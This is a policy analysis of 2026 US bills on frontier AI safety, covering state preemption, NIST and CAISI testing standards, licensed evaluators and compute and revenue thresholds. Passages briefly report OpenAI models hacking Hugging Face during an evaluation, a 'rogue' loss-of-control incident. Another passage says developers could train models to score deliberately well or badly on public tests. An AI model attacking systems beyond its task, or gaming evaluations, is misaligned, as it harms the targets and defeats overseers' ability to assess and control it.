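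The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit over its meaning. It might mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case the Illinois audit would survive, or it might mean obligations beyond those in the federal law. The bill would ban states from enforcing rules as well as adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors wanted it to cover existing laws, and they say so in their summary. A court might still give more weight to the text of the statute than to a summary.

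The incident-reporting part also seems to cover more than the sponsors intended. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as posted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, limits the other two areas to catastrophic risk, but this one includes any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The federal law might displace a state rule requiring developers of medical chatbots to report dangerous advice given to patients, even though it would not require such reports itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in July that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

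ARI's main complaint was about timing, because preemption would begin at once and the federal verification market would take years to set up. The wait differs for each duty. If a president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, state rules in the three areas would lose their force that day, and the federal replacements would arrive later:

- **Incident reports:** the government would have until 28 December 2027 to open its reporting channel. Until then, developers would have to report only incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and those to law enforcement.
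- **Safety frameworks:** the federal duty to publish one would begin on 1 July 2028, leaving a year in which no American law required a framework.
- **Annual audits:** the federal audit would also begin on 1 July 2028, six months after the Illinois one would have started.
- **Licensed evaluators:** these could take longest, since the first license has no deadline.

The delay to audits would be fairly short. Losing the frameworks and incident reports that some states already require would matter more. Congress could avoid most of this problem by leaving each state requirement in place until its federal equivalent takes effect.

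The July bill would leave states some role. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers for federal penalties. Illinois could therefore seek up to $1 million a day from a developer that skipped its federal audit, far more than under its own law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement might end it. The bill would also let states set rules for their own AI purchases, so Illinois could presumably refuse to buy from companies that had not had an outside audit.

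The revised version that Trahan's office summarized on 19 November would keep stronger state rules, so federal law would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum. Illinois's law requires audits of more of a developer's duties than the July bill does, but its penalties are lower. It also defines a reportable "loss of control" more narrowly, requiring death or bodily injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act does not have. The July breach of Hugging Face would probably not have qualified under the Illinois definition. A court comparing the two laws provision by provision might uphold the Illinois audit and still prefer the federal rule on incidents. It won't be clear who decides which rules are stronger until Trahan publishes the full text.

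The risks Cruz mentioned in public were biological and nuclear threats. If the September Senate draft overrode state laws only on those threats, Illinois might have kept the parts of its audit that cover cyberattacks and loss of control.

The SAFE AI Act's effect on state law is unclear. If a federal law doesn't address preemption, courts generally displace a state law only if it conflicts with the federal one or if Congress has clearly taken over the whole field. A yearly audit of a company's promises doesn't obviously conflict with government tests of its models, so the Illinois audit would have a good chance of surviving if the Act doesn't address preemption.

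### One national rule or a federal minimum

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act don't want developers to face different rules in each state. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office that the bill offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Each extra state law means more lawyers, filings and deadlines for developers. In the worst case, one state might require a developer to publish a test result that another state wanted kept secret.

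State laws on catastrophic risk aren't much of a patchwork yet, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. OpenAI has endorsed this approach and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Connecticut has since copied California's whistleblower protections, including the computing and revenue thresholds, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

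Illinois has also tried to avoid duplicate audits. Its emergency management agency must designate any federal law it finds substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then comply with Illinois law by following the federal one. California and New York have similar clauses, but only Illinois requires the federal law to include independent audits. With a federal minimum standard, a developer might need just one audit for both governments, which would remove much of the extra cost.

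The case for a single rule would get stronger if states began to diverge, and Massachusetts may soon do so. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state's Senate passed a provision in July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond an audit. The House left the provision out of its version of the bill, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree. Supporters of preemption could cite the provision as the start of a patchwork. Opponents could answer that a state was about to try the kind of test Congress has been arguing over, and that section 9 would forbid it.

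Opponents also want a fallback if federal officials enforce the law weakly or not at all. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" and called state lawmakers a backstop when Congress stalls. The Illinois law provides a fallback because a developer that chooses to comply through a federal law violates Illinois law if it then breaks the federal rules, so the state could sue even if the Justice Department didn't. Under section 9, Illinois would probably lose that power and have to rely on the weaker right to bring federal claims.

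Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations made the same demand of the Senate in their coalition letter of 16 September, while Thune was still negotiating. They asked for a "strong floor" of federal rules, with states free to go further, and warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

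That warning assumes the federal standards would be weaker, which is only partly true of the July bill. The bill would examine the largest developers much more strictly than Illinois does, but could exempt some companies that Illinois covers. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years would need an Illinois audit but not a federal one. The legal research group LawAI argued that Congress should reject the June draft, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

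Democrats have been divided. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper, and ARI had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Trahan defended the draft the next day in a WBUR interview, *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026). Her November revision gives the critics much of what they wanted, but it removes the uniform national rule that had been one of Obernolte's main reasons for supporting the bill.

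## How the plans connect to NIST standards

A compulsory test needs a written method and someone to decide which results are good enough. NIST is the obvious agency to write the method, since it has worked on measurement since 1901 and houses CAISI, the main federal AI testing body. But the link between NIST and the testing bills is weak. The June discussion draft would have had CAISI write voluntary standards and license the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced that part of the draft in July, mentions neither CAISI nor NIST. Two other bills, H.R. 9363 and the VET AI Act, would have NIST produce voluntary testing guidelines.

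### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A technical standard describes an agreed way of doing something, precisely enough that two people can check whether a product meets it. A guideline recommends practices and lets users adapt them. Companies can normally ignore both kinds of NIST document, because Congress set NIST up to measure things, not to enforce rules. The main exceptions are inside government. Federal agencies, for example, have to use NIST's cryptography standards, but only because a separate law lets the commerce secretary make them compulsory.

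Under the voluntary arrangement, companies will show NIST unfinished products and argue frankly about methods, partly because NIST can't fine them for what it learns. But developers can also disregard guidelines they dislike.

Congress can give such a document legal force in several ways:

- It can name the document in a statute. Congress did this for toys in 2008, when it turned an industry safety standard into federal law.
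- It can order a regulator to adopt a standard. The same 2008 law told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to write rules for cribs and strollers at least as strict as the voluntary standards that already existed.
- It can treat compliance as evidence of care. An Ohio law of 2018 gives businesses a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programs reasonably follow a recognized framework, such as NIST's framework for cybersecurity. A business may still ignore the framework, but it loses the defense.

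Naming a document is the quickest method, but it would leave an outdated test in force until Congress amended the law.

A statute can avoid this problem by also covering later editions. Warner's bill does this only in its definition of an AI "security vulnerability". In the text from the Office of Sen. Warner, that definition includes the attacks described in a particular NIST report on adversarial machine learning "or successor publication". NIST could therefore widen a definition in federal law by revising a technical report. That is harmless enough for a list of hacking techniques, but if a NIST document set the score a model needed before release, developers would reasonably want a chance to object before NIST changed it.

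Adoption by a regulator gives them that chance, but it is slower. A federal agency that writes an outside document into its rules generally adopts one edition and has to amend the rules to adopt the next. The FRONTIER Act would require public notice and comment for every regulation under it, so each update could take months.

### What NIST and CAISI have ready

NIST's best-known document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, finished in January 2023. The framework sorts an organization's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises the organization to find out what could go wrong, put somebody in charge of each risk, and keep checking. But it lets the organization decide how much risk to accept, so no company can fail it. An auditor could use it as a checklist, but it would be little help in testing a model.

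In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, also in final form. It lists 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. It too sets no passing levels.

The NIST document closest in subject to the testing bills covers the misuse of powerful models. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft advises developers to work out how people might misuse a model, set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance, and measure the risk before release. In January 2026 CAISI released a separate draft for comment on running automated benchmark tests of language models and reporting the results, which would help testers produce scores that others can compare and reproduce. Automated benchmarks can show what a model knows, but they are poor evidence of whether a beginner could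 use that knowledge in a laboratory.

None of these documents contains a complete test for catastrophic risk, with a method and a passing level. CAISI's own testing comes closest. In late 2024, under its old name, it published joint tests with its British counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology and cyberattacks among other subjects. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. These reports show that CAISI can test models, but they are not standards, because another laboratory could not repeat the work from the reports alone.

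A workable standard would probably publish the test procedure and scoring rules but keep the questions confidential. Public questions about making pathogens would help people who want to cause harm, and developers could train their models to score well on them, or badly if a low score meant approval.

CAISI is also small. It started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to let it test their major models before and after release. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay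 for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. Testing every new internal version at five developers could take nearly 90 evaluators, who would cost about $27 million a year at the same rate.

By the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, CAISI had also lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, had joined in 2024 to lead its safety work. An office this size can't easily absorb such departures, and the next head of testing would have to build up the same expertise while writing the methods the bills assume will exist.

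### H.R. 9363: a testing center without regulatory power

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law. The text prepared for the vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST.

It would offer developers voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations, covering cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would help NIST's laboratories develop standards, guidelines and best practices for testing AI systems. It would also check whether companies were adopting those standards and, if not, what was stopping them. These checks could be quite useful to Congress. For example, if they showed that two of the five largest developers had ignored a biological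 testing guideline, that would be a good argument for making the guideline compulsory.

The bill gives the center's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the center could not compel anything. The center would need a company's consent to publish information the company hands over, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

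This restriction makes sense for a voluntary program, because few companies would volunteer evidence for use against themselves. It would cause trouble alongside a compulsory program. Suppose a developer lets the center test a model and hands over laboratory notes showing that the model can guide a beginner through making a toxin. The center could warn the developer. But if the commerce secretary then tried to restrict the model under another law, the developer would argue that the government couldn't use the notes. It might make the same argument about the center's own test results, since the company provided the model. The bill doesn't settle whether the restriction covers those results. Congress could fix the problem by exempting evidence of serious danger from the restriction, though some developers might then decline to take part.

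The SAFE AI Act draft takes nearly the opposite approach, since it would let CAISI impose binding limits on developers. If Congress liked both bills, it would have to decide whether CAISI should be a trusted adviser or a regulator. One office could do both jobs, but developers would be less open with an adviser that could also punish them.

The committee mainly discussed funding. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, although the section setting up the center would expire five years after enactment. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the amendment after acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figure, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, promised to work on it, Roll Call reported.

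The bill would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at no more than the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15, then withdrew that one too. Fifteen specialists would be a real improvement for an office with a $10 million budget, but a biology team and a cyber team might take most of them, leaving few to study deception or loss of control.

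The committee approved several related bills the same day. One would have NIST start a pilot program on documenting AI models, and another would have it run a program to track their flaws. Both programs would be voluntary for companies.

### The VET AI Act: guidelines for outside evaluators

Hickenlooper's Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI (VET AI) Act covers evaluators as well as evaluations. He introduced the latest version, S. 2615, on 31 July 2025 with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. Todd Young joined as a cosponsor on 26 February 2026, according to the official record, GovInfo's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill tracker PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* lists Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as joining the same day. The bill has two sponsors from each party.

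NIST would work with other agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups to write "detailed specifications, guidelines, and recommendations" for third-party evaluators, according to *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*, from the Office of Sen. Shelley Moore Capito. Those evaluators would verify how companies develop and test their AI systems. An earlier text, the U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act*, covers both "internal and external assurances", meaning checks by the company itself and by outsiders.

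The commerce secretary would have to set up a committee of up to 20 members within 90 days of NIST publishing the guidelines. The committee would have a year to report its recommendations on what qualifications evaluators should have and how to accredit them.

Neither the guidelines nor the committee's advice would be binding. Capito presented this as an advantage, calling the bill "commonsense" and stressing that companies could choose whether to adopt the guidelines. On its own, the bill could not make a developer accept outside testing. Its value would be in supplying criteria that the mandatory bills lack. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to judge whether an evaluator's staff were qualified and its methods adequate, but it contains no detailed criteria for either. The official could adopt those produced under the VET AI Act.

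The two bills' timetables conflict, however. If a president signed both bills on 1 July 2027, the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would be due on 28 December. If NIST published its VET guidelines a year after enactment, on 1 July 2028, the committee's advice on qualifications could arrive as late as 29 September 2029. The Commerce Department would have to write its first licensing rules without that advice and revise them afterwards. It might be better to pass the VET AI Act first, or to let the department issue provisional licenses until the committee gives its advice.

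An earlier version of the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk, but never became law. S. 2615 will lapse in January, and as of early December 2026 Hickenlooper does not appear to have announced whether he will reintroduce it. His November letter to Schumer and Van Hollen suggests he is still interested, because he asked them to support a "third-party evaluation ecosystem," which the bill is meant to build.

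### What replaced CAISI in the FRONTIER Act

The June discussion draft would have put standards and enforcement in one office, CAISI, which would have written guidelines on AI security and licensed the evaluators, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The guidelines would have been voluntary for developers, but evaluators applying for a license would have had reason to follow them because CAISI would also have judged their applications. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which could also have collected fees from evaluators and large developers. NIST and the Energy Department would also have run a testbed program to develop automated, reproducible evaluations.

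The July bill gives the licensing job to the new Under Secretary for AI Security and refers to standards only in general terms:

- A large developer's safety framework must explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices for reducing risk.
- The yearly auditor must follow "generally accepted" auditing methods.
- The Under Secretary must take "relevant" practices and methods into account when setting minimum requirements for the evaluators' assessments.

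NIST's risk framework would almost certainly count as a widely accepted national practice. But a developer could satisfy the first requirement with a few paragraphs on how it governs, maps, measures and manages its risks, and it would still choose its own limits. The second requirement uses a phrase from accounting, "generally accepted", which has a definite meaning there because a recognized board writes the rules. AI safety auditing has no such board, so an auditor and a developer could agree on almost any respectable-looking method.

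The licensed evaluators would propose their own tests, so two of them might measure the same danger in ways that cannot be compared. The bill allows, but does not require, the Under Secretary to prevent this by making all of them run a NIST test as a minimum.

Two less prominent provisions would give official methods more weight than the general language suggests, and one of them concerns lawsuits against evaluators. Under the July House text, an evaluator cannot be guilty of willful misconduct if it met its legal obligations and followed all applicable "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations by the Under Secretary". Even informal advice could therefore protect an evaluator in court, much as Ohio's law protects a business that follows a cybersecurity framework. A NIST guideline would have this effect only if the Under Secretary recommended it. Evaluators would have good reason to follow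 the Under Secretary's advice closely, but less reason to look for dangers it didn't mention.

The other provision covers emergency orders. If the secretary of commerce has published methods for judging an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary must apply them in a written technical assessment before issuing a final order against a model. NIST could write those methods. Once they were published, a developer could point to any step the secretary had skipped, and a judge could check the assessment against them. But the bill requires no technical assessment if the secretary hasn't published methods, so a secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any.

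In the summer of 2026, Obernolte was sponsoring one bill with a testing center that had no authority and another with a powerful official who had no dedicated budget. Neither bill mentions the other. The simplest fix would be to add a sentence requiring the Under Secretary to use NIST's testing methods where they exist and to explain any departure from them publicly. Trahan's revision would set up a proper Office of AI Security, and its full text could specify how that office should work with NIST.

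Cantwell's October framework would have NIST write the safety standards. Because she is expected to chair the committee, her framework is probably the most likely way for NIST standards to get into a 2027 testing bill.

Some outside groups also want Congress to set standards. Within two days of the election, the tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress asked it to do so, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Such support is weak evidence that companies would accept mandatory standards, because a company could welcome a voluntary guideline but oppose a compulsory passing level.

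### One biological test under two bills

A hypothetical experiment shows how much a standard would have to specify. Testers want to know whether a new model helps beginners make a biological weapon. They recruit 60 volunteers with no laboratory training and ask them to grow and process a harmless microbe, using much the same steps as for a dangerous one. Half can use the model with its filters off, while the other half have only a search engine. In the first group, 18 of 30 succeed, compared with 9 of 30 in the second, so the model raises the success rate by 30 percentage points.

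Suppose the limit is 20 points. The model seems to fail, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 54 points. If groups of 300 people each had produced the same success rates, the range would be about 22 to 38 points, entirely above the limit. So a standard would have to set the group size and specify whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to one end of the range. It would also have to specify what the new model is compared with, because beginners who already had last year's model might gain only 5 points from the new one.

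| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | H.R. 9363 (June text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the method | The evaluator proposes it and the Under Secretary approves it | CAISI, with NIST's laboratories |
| Who runs the test | The evaluator or its subcontractor, though it might review the developer's own test instead | CAISI, if the developer agrees |
| Who sets the passing level | The developer at first; the evaluator then judges whether it is adequate | Nobody |
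| What follows a bad result | Recommended fixes, or an emergency order if the danger is imminent | A warning, which the developer can ignore |

Suppose the developer has set its own threshold at 40 points under the FRONTIER Act. The result of 30 would pass the yearly audit, and the licensed evaluator would have to decide whether 40 was too high. An evaluator that compared the new model with last year's would see an effect of 5 points and might not worry about the limit. The Under Secretary could settle both questions for everyone by writing the comparison and the limit into the minimum requirements.

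H.R. 9363 would probably produce a better experiment. CAISI would have to consult the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies, and it could use classified knowledge to choose the steps that matter most in making a weapon. If the developer agreed to the test, CAISI would report the 30 points and the uncertainty around them. But the bill sets no limit and gives nobody the power to set one, so the developer could release the model immediately afterward.

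Congress could combine the two by having CAISI design the experiment, licensed evaluators run it, and the Under Secretary set the limit in a published rule. NIST's scientists are well suited to designing the experiment because they can calculate how many volunteers are needed to measure a 20-point effect reliably. Whether it is acceptable to give a would-be poisoner that much help is a political judgment, and NIST's risk framework leaves such judgments to its users.

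## Which models and companies would be covered

The FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and the Illinois law all set the coverage threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law then use financial criteria to sort developers, while Warner's bill bases coverage only on what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models are below the compute threshold.

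### Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said the same on social media and added that some models had used considerably less.

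The FRONTIER Act's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. Anthropic's count seems to match. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes later training. If Anthropic had counted only the first stage, some of these models might still be above the line.

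"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the line and that several of the smaller Opus models are below it. One model above 10^26 is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but most of the act's duties apply to "frontier models" and not to everything a covered company makes. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, Anthropic would not have to do any of the following for a Claude model below the line:

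- publish a report when it releases the model
- apply its safety framework to the model
- report critical safety incidents involving the model
- include the model in its quarterly summaries of risks from internal use

The licensed evaluator would have little reason to examine such a model either. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a risk from a smaller model would not count as one, even if the model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. For the same reason, the commerce secretary could not normally issue an emergency order against it. Officials worried about the model would have to use something like the export controls they used in June. Under S. 2938, Anthropic could release the model without taking part in the Energy Department's program.

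McCandlish believes the compute line has already failed once, saying that relying on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the breach fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But compute may not have been the only obstacle, because SB 53, like the Illinois law, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The models were also OpenAI's, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

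Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. Before the disclosure, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that Mythos took about 10^27 operations. It assumed that 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, ran at 40% of that rate for three months, for a total of roughly 1.3 × 10^27. A quarter of the chips running for one month would have done about 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at around 3 × 10^26 and is now considering a quarter of that, which would move them below the threshold.

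Under the July bill, neither a developer's registration statement nor its report on a model would have to state how much compute was used to train the model. A developer could decide that a model was below the compute threshold without telling anyone, although a licensed evaluator might ask to see the records.

### How quickly the line goes out of date

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model on the market had crossed it then, and the first to do so was Grok 3 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Developers have since learned to get much more out of each operation. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year.

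At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take a sixth as many in a year and a thirty-sixth in two years. The table also gives a rough computing cost, based on the Mythos estimate's chip speed and utilization and an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Date | Operations for the same capability | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| December 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $12 million |
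| December 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2 million |

Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot to these costs, and the sixfold rate is only one estimate. But even with a threefold yearly gain, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years. The FRONTIER Act's slow start makes this worse, because if the largest developers had until April 2029 to hire an evaluator, the same capability would by then take about 1.5 × 10^24 operations at the sixfold rate.

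Whether this makes the line too high depends on the kind of danger. A person trying to grow a virus in 2028 will need about the same help as in 2026, so a cheap model that provides it will be about as dangerous as an expensive one is now. For hacking, a model's absolute capability may matter less, because defenders with newer models could find and fix the flaws that an older model can exploit, if they do so before attackers use them.

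The number of models above the threshold will also grow, because the leading developers keep buying more chips. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If outsiders have been overestimating training compute, as Anthropic suggests, those projections may be too high. Still, a fixed threshold could easily cover hundreds of large but harmless models while missing small dangerous ones.

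The July text requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years in light of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise it. It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision changes this rule. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but it lets the developer argue otherwise and allows the European Commission to amend the figure.

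Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, McCandlish said, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. That gives the proposal some credibility, though a company of Anthropic's size can also afford the paperwork. But the lower threshold would soon be outdated, so Congress would have to let someone keep lowering it. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers need about 15 months to cut the computing for a given level of capability by a factor of ten.

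Developers can also make a strong model with less training by "distillation", in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The July text counts the small model's own training but does not clearly count the large model's. A small model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might therefore fall below the threshold even if the large model took 3 × 10^26. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the state removed that provision in March 2026. Training compute also excludes the computation used to answer questions, which accounts for much of the cost of newer reasoning models.

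### The revenue and spending tests

For the largest American companies, the revenue and spending tests are much easier to apply. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

| Company | Revenue test | Spending test | A model above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Passes | Almost certainly passes | Probably |
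| OpenAI | Passes | Almost certainly passes | Probably |
| Google | Passes | Almost certainly passes | Very likely |
| Meta | Passes | Almost certainly passes | Likely |
| SpaceX | Passes, with all its businesses | Probably passes | Yes, Grok 3 |

Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing (Fortune, "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...", November 2026). This implies costs of about $17.6 billion. OpenAI reportedly had $10 billion in quarterly revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen", November 2026), which implies costs of about $21 billion. Spending on serving customers doesn't count as development, but if half of OpenAI's costs did count, the company passed the three-year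 spending test in a single quarter.

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta each take in more than $5 billion every two weeks. SpaceX, which bought Grok's developer, xAI, early in 2026, could pass the revenue test through its rocket and satellite internet businesses. Its AI spending is harder for outsiders to determine, but the bill counts spending on buildings and equipment attributable to AI development, so xAI's huge data centers would probably bring the total above $10 billion.

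SpaceX could also point to a gap in the bill's definition of "affiliates". The bill adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. A court would probably not let a company escape the top tier that way, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would close the gap.

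The money tests identify companies that can afford an evaluator, but they are a poor guide to which models need one, because a company's revenue from advertising or rockets doesn't affect whether its model can help make a weapon. Anthropic's June proposal seems sensible on this point, because it would select developers by size and then apply a lower compute threshold to their models.

### Internal, modified and open-weight models

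Some of the strongest models are not on the market. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train these internal models, the company's risk summaries and the licensed evaluator's work would cover them under the FRONTIER Act, but the public would get no model report before release. Warner's bill would not yet apply to them, while the SAFE AI Act draft would require government tests before internal use.

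The FRONTIER Act may not cover models that a company is still evaluating. It applies only to models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company could argue that evaluating a model isn't using it in commerce. Courts usually read "commerce" broadly, so the argument might fail. But the sponsors would do well to mention evaluations explicitly, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one.

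**Fine-tuned versions** of a model can cross the threshold after its release. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the new version totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. That rule is sensible when one company does all the training, but its effect is less clear when a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it to legal work. SB 53 counts the computing that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so the start-up would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act leaves out those words, so on a strict reading the start-up would have to send the government incident reports and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for missing one.

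**Open-weight models** are harder to control because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Under the July text, releasing an existing model's weights would count as a substantial modification if the release called for a new risk assessment, and the developer would then have to publish a new report. But if an evaluator found a serious danger after the release, an emergency order would stop only further distribution.

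**Chinese developers** release the best open-weight models, and some of these fall far below the compute line. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training as six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses to process a given piece of text) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. DeepSeek, which has since released stronger models, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the line.

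Like S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that met its threshold for coverage. Testing is easier if the model is open-weight, since American officials can download it without permission. Warner's bill might reach further, because an American cloud company that offered a dangerous Chinese model could count as its "provider" and have to give the NSA access 21 days before offering it.

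**Small firms** could become the largest gap in coverage. A firm that trained a 10^26 model for $70 million would fall far below the $1 billion of spending that triggers the FRONTIER Act's audit. It would still have to report on its models and incidents, but a competitor that reached the same capability a year later for $12 million would face neither requirement. The California Legislature anticipated this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future. A November report for the state recommends baseline standards for "all AI companies", according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That would close the gap, but it could also burden thousands of firms whose software couldn't hurt anyone.

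### Defining a model by its capabilities

A definition based on capability, like Warner's, would cover an efficient Claude model, a distilled copy or a small firm's chemistry assistant if it could do serious harm. Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also covers a "system combining multiple artificial intelligence models". The FRONTIER Act counts each model's training separately, so it could miss AI agents that are dangerous only when they work together.

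Kaplan's data give another reason to look at capabilities directly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The testers used different settings for different models, so small differences mean little, but a 12-point gap is harder to explain that way. Later training can evidently add a lot of capability that early measurements don't show.

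Under any capability definition, including Warner's, somebody must test a model to learn whether the law requires a test. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before it buys the chips. It may also be able to forecast the model's general ability, but it can't be sure whether the finished model will help with a pathogen. That can also change after release, when users connect the model to better tools.

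The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds with keeping the law's scope clear and narrow, while acknowledging that the definition of a frontier model could be better. California's criteria for revising that definition favor simple rules that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Compute is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard to verify because most developers keep their figures secret. A public company's revenue meets all three criteria well but is the measure least related to danger.

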